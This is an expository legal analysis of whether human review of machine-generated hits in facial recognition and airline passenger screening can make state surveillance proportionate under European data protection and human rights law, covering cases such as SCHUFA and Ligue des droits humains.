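# Human review of machine-generated hits in state surveillance: can it make the surveillance proportionate?

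## How machine selection, human review and proportionality fit together

States search large collections of personal data for the few people who interest their police, border guards or intelligence services. They run software over airline bookings, phone and internet traffic, and the faces of people who walk past a camera, and the software singles out a small share for a closer look. A hit is a person, record or message that the software has singled out and nobody has checked yet. Courts and legislators have often accepted such searches on condition that a person checks each hit before it has consequences for anyone. This check is called human review, and a hit that the reviewer accepts and passes on for action is a confirmed hit. The search must also be proportionate under the law, which means that it suits its aim, is necessary and does not harm people's rights more than the aim justifies.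 Whether human review can make the whole search proportionate depends largely on what reviewers can do with the hits they receive.

A police stop in London shows how officers can act on a hit even when they doubt it. On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson, a volunteer community worker, walked past a police camera near London Bridge station. Software compared his face with a watchlist of people the Metropolitan Police were looking for and raised an alert, because he looked very much like his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother, who had allegedly broken bail in a case of grievous bodily harm against Thompson. After such an alert, officers compare the two images and decide what to do. According to the High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the list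 but still questioned him, made him prove who he was and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. They stopped only after they had checked the brother's entry on the police computer and a photograph of Thompson's passport on his phone had confirmed his identity. The police later agreed to pay him a settlement.

The camera confused two brothers, which is an understandable mistake because brothers look alike. The review is more interesting, because the officers rightly doubted the match and the questioning continued anyway.

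### From search to action

In London the whole process took place on one pavement, but with airline passengers it takes longer and involves several offices. Passenger data, often called PNR ("passenger name record"), are the booking records that airlines hold on each traveller and must send to the authorities. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), each member state has a passenger information unit, a national office that collects these records from the airlines, stores and processes them, and passes the results on.

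The European Commission (2020) reviewed the system and described its steps. Airlines send the records one to two days before departure. Software then compares every record with databases of wanted people and objects, and with pre-determined criteria, which are search patterns that people set in advance. A pattern might pick out travellers who booked through an agency that traffickers favour, who took a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would choose, or whose luggage does not fit the length of their stay. Staff at the unit look at each hit and confirm or discard it. Confirmed hits go to the police, customs or another authority, which may then examine the passenger. Later, data protection officers and outside supervisors can audit the records of the search and of the review.

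The Commission found that police and customs in some countries told the units little about what became of the hits the units had sent them, citing confidentiality, data protection and the slow pace of investigations. The units' staff wanted this feedback to improve their searches, and it is hard to see how a reviewer could learn to tell good hits from bad ones without it.

The two chains also differ in how the reviewer can check a hit. A London officer who is unsure about a face can resolve the doubt by asking the person, but this imposes the stop that the review should have prevented. An analyst in a passenger information unit can discard a hit without the traveller noticing, but can consult only files.

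### What review is for

Courts and legislators expect review to do three jobs. The most obvious is to filter out errors. A false positive is a hit on someone the system is not meant to find, and searches of passenger data produce many of them. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the leading judgment on those searches, the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that reviewers had found that at least five out of six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. This figure comes from the reviewers' own decisions, so it shows that they rejected most hits, but not how often they were right.

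Review should also supply reasons for suspecting the particular person, because a match with a pattern shows only that someone fits a type of traveller. The Court of Justice of the European Union therefore barred the units from passing on a hit unless the review finds something that can support a reasonable suspicion. The Metropolitan Police have had a similar policy since September 2024, under which an alert alone does not give an officer sufficient grounds to arrest, search or detain anyone.

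Some hits are harder to review than others. If the software has matched a traveller with an entry on a watchlist, the reviewer has to find out whether the two records belong to the same person, and a date of birth or passport will often settle it. If the traveller has merely fitted a pattern, there is no second record to compare. The reviewer then has to find something that the pattern did not already contain, because otherwise the "individual" suspicion is only the software's output, approved by a person.

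Human review should also make someone answerable, so that an official can explain afterwards why a hit went forward and a court can test the explanation. For passenger data, the EU judges therefore required the units to document their reviews. They also told the authorities to prefer the reviewer's result where it differs from the machine's, and insisted that a court hearing a complaint be able to examine the grounds and evidence behind the decision. But a named reviewer can also be a convenient person to blame. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns that adding a human should not become a means of deflecting accountability for the system's decisions. An analyst who did not choose the software, cannot change its criteria and has a queue to clear is poorly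 placed to bear that responsibility.

### The proportionality test, step by step

Two legal texts govern most of the systems in Europe. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and permits a public authority to interfere only "in accordance with the law" and where "necessary in a democratic society" for listed purposes such as national security or the prevention of crime. The Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU, and its members when they apply EU law. Article 7 of the Charter protects privacy, Article 8 protects personal data, and Article 52(1) sets the conditions for limiting either right. EDPS (2025) treats those conditions as following the Convention's, so the two sets can be analysed together.

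A court first asks whether the measure interferes with the right. For the Court of Justice of the European Union, giving personal data to a public authority is already an interference, whatever happens to the data next and even if no one is inconvenienced. EDPS (2020) likewise treats collection, storage, use and disclosure as limitations on the right, each of which needs justification. Human review of hits takes place after the authority has obtained the data, so it cannot change whether there was an interference.

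*Legality.* The measure must rest on rules clear enough for people to foresee how officials will use them. For human review, this means the rules must tell reviewers what to look for and what to do when they find nothing. Legality was the only step at issue in the London case, and the claimants did not raise proportionality. Holgate and Farbey upheld the police policy of September 2024, which replaced the one in force when officers stopped Thompson. They stressed that legality is a separate question that comes before proportionality. The judgment therefore did not decide whether an officer's glance at two photographs makes live facial recognition proportionate.

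The Charter also requires a limitation to leave the essence of the right intact. Human review has little bearing on this requirement. On this point, the judges in the passenger case relied on the limited range of information that bookings reveal and on the ban on processing sensitive data, such as data about religion or health.

*Aim.* Fighting terrorism and serious crime passes easily. Reviewers help at the margin, by discarding hits that concern only ordinary crime.

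*Suitability* requires that the measure be capable of contributing to its aim, and the EU judges relied on human review most heavily here. They held that, given the number of false positives, the suitability of the passenger system "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check that follows. The test is not very strict, though. The judges conceded that wrong hits and missed targets both count against the system, but found it suitable because it had already identified some passengers who posed a risk.

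*Necessity.* A court then asks whether a less intrusive measure would be enough, and for personal data EU law requires the measure to be "strictly necessary". Good review limits how many people's records reach the police, but it cannot show that the state had to search everyone. That depends on the alternatives, such as covering fewer flights or keeping the data for a shorter time.

The last step, balancing, weighs the harm to rights against the importance of the aim. Review reduces the harm when an analyst discards a false hit before the police approach the traveller. It also adds to the harm, because a person now reads the traveller's file. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023), a study of British security agencies and police, therefore lists human inspection among six factors for judging the intrusion that automated analysis causes,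 along with others such as the datasets and the tool's design. When five hits in six are wrong, most of the files that reviewers read belong to people who should not have been flagged.

### Grounds for doubt

Review has most to offer on suitability and balance, and there it helps only if reviewers catch errors. Three things make that doubtful.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output with too little checking, even against contrary evidence. Experiments have found it among experienced radiologists, and there are examples in police work too. From 2017, police in Durham, in the north of England, used software to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. According to the EDPS, officers kept the final decision but in practice frequently followed the score. If a reviewer accepts a hit mainly because the machine produced it, the decision is effectively automated. The paper borrows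 the term "quasi-automation" for this.

Review volume is the number of hits that reviewers must handle in the time they have. Looking for contrary evidence takes time, so a long queue makes automation bias worse. The EDPS cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme of 2016 to 2019 that matched tax data against welfare claims and sent debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded the number sent, and many staff processed them without proper review.

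Opacity means that the reviewer cannot see why the software picked someone. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that organisations install a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Opacity makes that check harder. For passenger data, the EU judges ruled out self-learning systems, meaning software that can change its own criteria or their weights without human intervention. They did so partly because nobody might be able to work out why such a system had produced a hit, which would make human review pointless.

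The three problems make one another worse. A reviewer who has an unexplained hit to assess and hundreds more waiting has little to go on except that the machine flagged it. Review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to reject a hit, and does reject it when it is wrong. Reviewers may have even the authority only formally. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into categories. Advisers could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged them from doing so or forbade it.

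### What review does to the numbers

Suppose a state searches the records of 10 million people, of whom 100 are real targets. The software finds 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

With an error rate of 0.1%, only 90 of roughly 10,090 hits are correct, so the precision, the share of hits that are right, is below 1%. Precision is this low because the base rate, the share of real targets among all the people searched, is only one in 100,000. When targets are that rare, even a tiny error rate applied to everyone else produces far more false hits than correct ones.

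Two reviewers might then check the machine's hits. One keeps 90% of the true hits and rejects 95% of the false ones. The other also keeps 90% of the true hits but rejects only 70% of the false ones.

| Stage | True hits | False hits | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 90 | about 10,000 | under 1% |
| After a reviewer who rejects 95% of false hits | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| After a reviewer who rejects 70% of false hits | 81 | 3,000 | under 3% |

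The careful reviewer spares 9,500 people any further attention, but about six in seven of the confirmed hits are still wrong. For a confirmed hit to be as likely right as wrong, the reviewer would have to reject more than 99% of the false hits. The lax reviewer sends the police 3,081 names, including 3,000 mistakes that a human has now approved.

On the same figures, only about one hit in 112 is real. A reviewer who rejected every hit unread would be right 99% of the time and catch nobody, so overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure of a reviewer's work. Errors on true hits and errors on false hits have to be counted separately. At five minutes per hit, reviewing every hit once takes about 840 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work for one person.

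Better software can raise precision more than better review can. If the software wrongly flagged 0.01% of people instead of 0.1%, there would be 1,000 false hits, and the lax reviewer would leave 300 of them alongside the 81 true ones. Precision would then be 21%, higher than the careful reviewer achieved with the worse software.

Not every system is like the invented example. In roughly the first eight months of 2024, the Metropolitan Police's cameras produced one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and Holgate and Farbey record that only 2.1% of alerts were false. Together these figures imply roughly one alert for every 700 faces. The police were looking for many people at once, with watchlists of around 10,000 to 17,000 names, so correct matches were far more common than in the invented example, and the error rate was also far lower. Whether a system needs human review to make up for its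 false positives therefore has to be assessed for each system separately. There is no legal threshold for that assessment. The EU judges treated false positives as a threat to proportionality without saying how many would be too many, as an article on Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional law, points out.

Reviewers see only the software's hits, so even a good reviewer cannot find the ten targets it missed. The reviewer also wrongly rejected nine true hits, which leaves 19 of the 100 targets undetected. A second look at the rejected hits could recover the nine. To learn about the ten, someone would have to test the software on known cases or happen to find those targets by other means.

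Human review does not undo the search itself. By the time a reviewer opens the first file, the software has searched the records of all 10 million people, and the review changes nothing for the 9.99 million who produced no hit. Over 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, the London cameras extracted and analysed the facial data of 1,707,194 people. Judges differ on how serious this kind of intrusion is. Holgate and Farbey thought it limited, partly because the police have no interest in passers-by who are not on a list. The Court of Justice of the European Union called the passenger system a serious interference because it is continuous, untargeted and systematic. Different retention rules may explain some of this disagreement. The London system deletes the biometric data of an unmatched face at once, while the passenger directive provided for keeping every traveller's booking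 for five years, whether or not it produced a hit.

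## GDPR Article 22 and its police counterpart

If a reviewer simply approves the machine's hits, the decision is effectively automated. European data protection law has restricted automated decisions since 1995. The current rules are Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and, for the police, Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive. Both apply only to decisions "based solely on automated processing". An authority can therefore try to avoid these rules by adding a human reviewer, and courts and regulators have had to decide how much that reviewer must contribute.

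### What Article 22 restricts

Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive required member states to give people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right covered decisions that had legal or other significant effects on a person and relied solely on processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. States could allow such decisions for contracts, or under a law that protected the person's interests. The directive did not extend to state security or criminal law, so it did not cover police searches. In 2008 the EU adopted a similar rule for the police, but only for data that countries exchanged with one another.

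The GDPR replaced the 1995 directive in May 2018. As Noguera (2024) explains in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, Article 22 of the GDPR applies when three conditions are met. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person concerned or affect them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention as examples of such decisions.

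An organisation may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person, or if the person has explicitly consented. People then have at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. Article 22 lists these rights only for contracts and consent, but the Court of Justice of the European Union has held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide them too. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or political opinions.

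The Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which binds organisations whether or not anyone invokes it. It rejected the reading that organisations may automate decisions until somebody objects, which the phrase "right not to be subject" could suggest.

A human can therefore enter the process at two points. If a person takes a real part before the decision is made, Article 22 does not apply. A person can also step in afterwards, at the individual's request, to correct an automated decision that one of the exceptions allowed. Human review of hits comes before the decision, so the authority risks breaching the prohibition if the reviewer contributes nothing.

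### Police and security services

When the police and other competent authorities process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR. The EU adopted both laws in 2016. The same data can fall under each law at different stages. For example, an airline handles its bookings under the GDPR, while the passenger information unit that searches them for terrorists works under the directive. Each law has a rule on automated decisions, and the two rules look alike but differ in several ways.

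| | GDPR, Article 22 | Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A right, which the Court reads as a prohibition | An instruction to member states to prohibit |
| Effect on the person | Legal, or similarly significant | Adverse legal, or significant |
| Exceptions | Contract, law or explicit consent | Law only |
| Minimum safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view and to contest | Human intervention |
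| Sensitive data | Explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, plus safeguards | Suitable safeguards; no profiling that results in discrimination |
| Right to information about the logic used | Yes | Not among the listed access rights |

Leaving out contracts and consent makes sense, because nobody meaningfully consents to a police search. But the remaining exception is wide. A parliament can pass a statute letting the police act directly on a machine's output, as long as people have a right to human intervention. That right helps a traveller whom officers have pulled aside, but it does very little for someone whose phone records an analyst has secretly opened, because people cannot ask for review of a decision they don't know about.

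The missing right to information matters for the same reason. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, a 2024 speech by a judge of the Court of Justice, describes an Austrian case that shows what the GDPR offers. A phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated credit check, although the credit agency told her that her rating was particularly high. The Court ruled in February 2025 that a person in her position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. The articles of the police directive give suspects no equivalent right, and member states may restrict even ordinary access to police files to protect an investigation.

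National security lies largely outside both laws. The EU treaties leave it to the member states, so an intelligence agency that searches data it already holds is bound by national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. EU law can still apply when governments use private companies. In 2020 the EU Court of Justice applied EU privacy law to French and Belgian rules that made telecom companies retain and analyse their customers' metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when, for the security services. The court required a person to re-examine any positive result before the state acted against the individual. The passenger data directive also bans adverse decisions taken only because of automated processing.

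### More than a token gesture

Neither Article 22 nor Article 11 defines "solely". The EU's data protection authorities set out a test for the GDPR in guidelines adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. Under that test, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and its oversight must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines also give an example close to surveillance. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to individuals without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

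Uber closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its systems detected signs of fraud. When the drivers challenged this in Amsterdam, the company argued that a specialist team in Kraków had made the decisions. A district court accepted this argument in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 because Uber had failed to show that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Nobody had spoken to the drivers before the decision, and Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications. In related rulings on the same day, the court treated other practices of Uber and its competitor Ola as automated decisions that the companies had to explain, including how they allocated rides and Ola's score for each driver's likelihood of fraud.

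These were disputes about work, but the fraud checks closely resembled a surveillance system. Software picked out people who looked suspicious, a distant office confirmed the suspicion, and the person learned of it when the consequences arrived. The court also expected the company to prove that its reviewers had made a difference, which would be hard for a police force that records only "hit confirmed".

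The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has tried to turn the general standard into practical questions. Its *Meaningful Human Intervention*, published as a consultation draft in March 2025, covers both the GDPR and the police directive. It is written for reviewers and the people who design the review process, and deals with reviewers' discretion, screens, workload and authority, and how an organisation trains and monitors them. The draft is not a checklist, and AP accepts that some questions will not fit every process.

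In several of its questions, AP asks whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm, can find out more, and can correct or disregard its data. In one of its examples, software flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late. A supervisor who knows about the worker's dental appointment can reject the flag at once, but one who sees only the clocking-in times has no basis for doing so. AP considers that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to make such judgements.

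That standard is hard for a surveillance analyst to meet, because analysts usually cannot call a traveller to ask why they took an odd route. AP also warns that further investigation can itself have a significant impact on the person.

AP finds meaningful review easier to organise for software that follows fixed rules than for machine learning, where the computer works out the link between input and output. It also cautions that focusing on the reviewer can distract from whether the decision should be made at all, since a careful human check does not make an unethical decision acceptable.

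### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

The guidelines and the Uber ruling concern what the human did. In December 2023 the Court of Justice focused instead on the automated score, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

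Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to order more. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court said yes, finding all three conditions met. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. It found "solely" satisfied because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and no human took part in producing the number. For the effect on the person, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Because the score played such a determining role, the Court treated it as a decision in itself.

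The Court also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, splitting the work between two companies could evade Article 22 and leave a gap in OQ's protection. SCHUFA would owe her no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how the score was produced.

The Court treated the score itself as the decision, which made the bank employee's role much less important. Noguera points out that a bank employee took the final step, and that companies had generally believed such a step kept them outside Article 22. After SCHUFA, the involvement of a person at the final step no longer settles whether the earlier calculation was "solely" automated. That person's conduct still matters for the effect condition, because a lender that often departed from the score could hardly be said to draw strongly on it.

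The Court gave no percentage for how often a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. Both that phrase and the finding that low scores led to refusal in almost all cases came from the Wiesbaden court's question, so the Court never had to set a threshold. It also left open whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

### Is a hit a decision?

SCHUFA is harder to apply to surveillance than to credit scoring, because a software flag on a booking only prompts someone to look more closely, whereas a bank that turns someone down has plainly made a decision.

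The search interferes with a traveller's privacy even if the analyst discards the hit. But Articles 22 and 11 require a legal or significant effect, and a discarded hit almost certainly has no such effect. A confirmed hit may lead to questioning, a missed flight or months of covert monitoring, and covert monitoring can seriously affect someone who doesn't know about it.

The regulators themselves seem to have been unsure whether surveillance counts as a legal effect. Their draft guidelines of October 2017 listed increased security measures or surveillance by the authorities as an example of one. The final version of February 2018 dropped this example but kept refusal of admission to a country. The omission leaves authorities without a clear statement that the rule covers surveillance, though it does not establish that the rule excludes it.

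There is a good case that SCHUFA applies to at least some hits. The key phrases in the two articles are nearly the same, and the GDPR's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", which describes an identity check or a border stop better than it describes a credit score. The division of labour is also similar, since one office produces the hit and another acts on it, and each can say that the other made the real decision. If officers stop almost everyone the software flags, the hit determines what happens to those people much as a low score determined what happened to OQ.

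An older border case supports this. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* describes how Spain refused entry to two Algerian men, husbands of Spanish citizens, only because Germany had entered alerts about them, without reasons, in the Schengen Information System, a shared police and border database. In 2006 the Court held that Spain should have checked for itself whether the men were a genuine and sufficiently serious threat. Advocate General Kokott, the Court's independent adviser in the case, had warned that adopting an alert automatically meant delegating the decision to the authority that issued it. The case is not a precedent on automated decisions, because it was about free movement and people had written the alerts, but the same objection applies to acting on an unexplained hit from a machine.

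The Court's surveillance rulings, however, seem to assume that a hit comes before the decision. In the metadata and passenger cases, the Court told authorities to have a person check each hit before taking any adverse measure, which would be odd if the hit were already a decision. Those rulings predate SCHUFA, but the judge's speech discusses them alongside it and does not suggest that SCHUFA changed them.

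Part of the argument about evasion also does not apply to police work. In SCHUFA the Court worried that nobody would be able to give OQ the information to which the GDPR entitled her. The police directive gives no right to that information, so the authorities have less to evade. And where one police force both runs the software and acts on the result, responsibility is not split between two organisations.

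A high acceptance rate is also weaker evidence than it appears. Two offices could each accept 950 of 1,000 hits.

| | Correct hits, all accepted | Wrong hits | Wrong hits rejected | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 950 | 50 | 50 | 950 |
| Office B | 700 | 300 | 50 | 950 |

These invented figures illustrate a real problem. Reviewers in Office A catch every wrong hit, while those in Office B approve five out of six. From outside, the two offices look identical. Only Office B would fail the guidelines' test of actual influence. SCHUFA could arguably cover both, since each acts on 95% of hits, although Office A's lawyers would reply that reviewers who verify every hit are not "drawing strongly" on the machine. To tell the offices apart, someone has to find out which hits were wrong.

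Human reviewers at passenger information units have rejected most of the hits they received, so the software clearly did not determine the outcome. The SCHUFA ruling is therefore a poor fit for passenger screening, and a much better fit for systems in which an alert leads straight to a stop.

SCHUFA most plausibly covers a hit when a serious consequence, such as an arrest or a refusal at the border, almost always follows. It probably does not cover a hit that only sends an analyst to another database. No court has settled this question for the police, and one could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

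If a hit counted as a decision under Article 11, the state would need a law that authorised it and provided safeguards, including a right to human intervention. Many surveillance programmes already rest on a statute, so this would change less than one might expect. But the statute would have to justify the automated selection itself, and could not rely on an officer's approval at the end.

### Britain's 2025 Act

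Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with new provisions. These put into law a test that EU regulators had left in guidance, under which a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define meaningful involvement. It requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far they reach the decision by profiling, and it allows ministers to specify by regulation which arrangements do or do not qualify.

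The larger change is that an organisation may now generally automate significant decisions if it tells people, lets them make representations and contest the outcome, and provides human intervention when they ask. The prohibition now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

The police have a parallel set of rules. Before the Act, a law had to require or authorise any significant decision they made solely by automated means. Now they need such a law, or explicit consent, only when the decision involves sensitive data. Such data include biometric data that the police use to identify someone, so facial recognition software remains under the stricter rule.

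Police forces may withhold the safeguards from the individual when necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation or to protect national security. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For covert work this may be more useful than the EU's right to human intervention, because it does not depend on the person finding out about the decision. However, a human might not review the decision until after the police have acted.

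Britain's intelligence agencies face an easier test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The process therefore passes if an analyst could have rejected a hit, even if the analyst approves everything unread. Under the EU guidelines, or the Act's own standard for the police, such a review is a token gesture. The agencies may also claim a separate exemption for national security.

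### The EU's plan to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed its own changes to Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU laws on data and technology. The proposal replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three existing exceptions applied. It also loosened the exception for contracts, so that a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

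EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The new wording changes less than the objection suggests, because a rule that allows something "only where" certain conditions hold still forbids it everywhere else, and the Court already reads the present text as such a prohibition. The change to the contract exception matters more, because it would remove an argument against automating decisions that staff are able to make. That change is relevant to lenders and employers but hardly affects the police, who do not rely on contracts with people to search their data.

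The member states at first resisted the weakening of Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that a February 2026 compromise text from the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, had dropped it. A May 2026 draft by the Council of the EU (2026) brought it back in part. The draft again amended the article, but restored the "right not to be subject" and listed the exceptions after it. The explanatory recital apparently kept the Commission's point on contracts, since it still provided that a company may automate a decision that a human could also take.

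Governments failed to agree on a text at the end of June, when Germany and Poland led a blocking minority, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). They settled their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament had not settled its own by then. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a site that scores them on privacy, and the July draft report from its lead committees did not yet cover every disputed issue. Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Negotiations between Parliament and the Council can still change any part of the text.

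None of this changes the police rule directly. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the February draft, left the necessary changes to the Law Enforcement Directive until after the EU has adopted the new regulation. Revising Article 11 would need a separate legislative step, in which governments could copy the GDPR's new wording or finally define what a human must do for a police decision not to count as solely automated.

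## The EU Court of Justice on airline passenger data

EU law describes human review of hits on airline passengers in unusual detail. The PNR Directive of 2016 requires every member state to have a person check each hit before the police receive it. In June 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the directive in *Ligue des droits humains*, a case brought by a Belgian human rights group, but interpreted it much more narrowly than many governments had. A good part of the judgment deals with what reviewers must do. The judgment also builds on earlier rulings, including one about people Spain had turned away and another about a planned agreement with Canada.

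### A search in two stages

The directive lists 19 headings of data that an airline must send if it already holds them. They include the passenger's name, contact details, itinerary, means of payment, baggage, seat, travel agency and companions, and passport details if the airline collects them. The airline sends the data before departure and again once boarding has closed. Passengers and travel agents supply much of this information when they book, and nobody verifies it. The Court of Justice of the European Union noted that single items may reveal little, but together they can reveal someone's travel habits, relationships, finances, diet or state of health.

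Software at the passenger information unit searches these records, and staff then review each hit. If the reviewer finds that a hit was wrong, the unit may keep a note of the error so that the same passenger does not trigger it again. This should help people who share a name with a suspect, although the unit then holds an extra record about them because of its own mistake.

The reviewers work for law enforcement. Under the directive, the unit must be an authority that fights terrorism and serious crime, or a branch of one, and the police can lend it staff. The unit also sets and revises the criteria together with the authorities that receive its confirmed hits.

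The European Commission gathered EU-wide figures for 2019. Software flagged 0.59% of the passengers whose data the units had collected, and reviewers passed on 0.11%. For every million passengers, this means about 5,900 hits, of which reviewers confirmed 1,100 and discarded 4,800. The Commission cited the figures to show how few travellers the system affects. The Court drew on the same document for its finding that at least five in six hits were wrong in 2018 and 2019. (The 2019 percentages alone give slightly less, about 81%.)

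These figures are based on the reviewers' own decisions, so the error rate appears to fall when reviewers miss more false hits. The rate would have been zero if the units had approved all 5,900 hits without reading them.

### The earlier cases: Spain and Canada

In *Commission v Spain* (2006), Spain had refused one Algerian husband of a Spanish citizen entry at the airport and another a visa because of German alerts. The alerts named the right men, so checking their identity would not have helped them. But Spain had not checked whether the alerts justified keeping them out. A country could enter an alert on grounds, such as a past conviction, that were not enough to exclude a close relative of an EU citizen who was using the right to free movement. The Court accepted that an alert was evidence against the men, but held that Spain had to corroborate it before refusing them. Spain could have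 asked Germany for its reasons through a network of national offices set up for this purpose.

Reviewers of passenger data face the same problem when a traveller matches a watchlist. Even if the traveller is clearly the person on the list, the reviewer needs to know why that person was listed before deciding whether the entry justifies action. Free movement law also gave the men in the Spanish case a strong legal position, but most travellers from outside the EU cannot rely on it.

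The Canadian case started in 2014, when the European Parliament asked the Court whether a planned agreement on sending passenger data to Canada was compatible with EU law. The draft barred Canada from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that significantly harmed passengers. In Opinion 1/15, delivered in July 2017, the Court took this requirement for human review into account but still found that the EU could not conclude the agreement as it stood, partly because the draft allowed airlines to send sensitive data and allowed Canada to keep data on all passengers after they had left the country.

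The opinion also addressed the quality of the hits that reviewers receive. The Court reasoned that automated analysis of unverified data always has some margin of error, and that the extent of the intrusion depends mainly on the models, criteria and databases used. It required the models and criteria to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and to identify people who might reasonably be suspected. The EU and Canada signed a new agreement in October 2024. According to the European Commission's policy overview, *Passenger name record (PNR)*, the new text meets all the Court's requirements.

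### The Belgian challenge

In July 2017 the Ligue des droits humains asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the Belgian law on passenger data. *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* explains that Belgium lets associations challenge a statute directly, without needing an affected individual. This option is useful against surveillance laws because people often do not know the software has flagged them. The Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice. Kuskonmaz (2026) counts the resulting judgment as the first in a series of legal challenges to the directive.

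The Court found that the directive seriously interfered with the privacy of nearly everyone who flies, but it did not strike the directive down. It followed the principle that when an EU law can be read in more than one way, judges should prefer the reading that makes it valid. It then interpreted one provision after another restrictively. A commentary on the judgment is titled *A Directive altered beyond recognition*.

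Several of these restrictions affect which hits arise. The directive allowed units to search any "relevant" database, and the Court limited this to databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have placed under alert. It feared that units could otherwise search the files of intelligence agencies and build a detailed profile of someone merely because they had booked a flight. The criteria must target people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism or serious crime, and must take account of circumstances that count against suspicion as well as for it. Units must revise them regularly, based on experience, to keep false positives to a minimum. The crimes must have at least an indirect link with air travel.

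The Court made the system's suitability depend on the human check. If reviewers in one country approve hits without examining them, a court there could therefore find the national system unsuitable, and so disproportionate, even if its statute copies the directive word for word.

### What reviewers must do

The directive devotes only a few lines to human review. The European Commission examined how member states were applying the directive in 2020 and found that all of them had made review compulsory, for example through the design of their IT systems and the units' internal procedures. An IT system can block a hit from being forwarded until somebody clicks on it, but the click doesn't prove that the person examined the hit.

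The judgment is more demanding. Under paragraphs 203 to 208, member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, so that staff in the same unit handle hits uniformly. Each unit must set objective review criteria that let an analyst verify whether, and to what extent, a hit really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the search that produced it was free of discrimination. The unit must hold back a hit if there are no grounds for reasonable suspicion or if the reviewer has reason to believe that the result is discriminatory.

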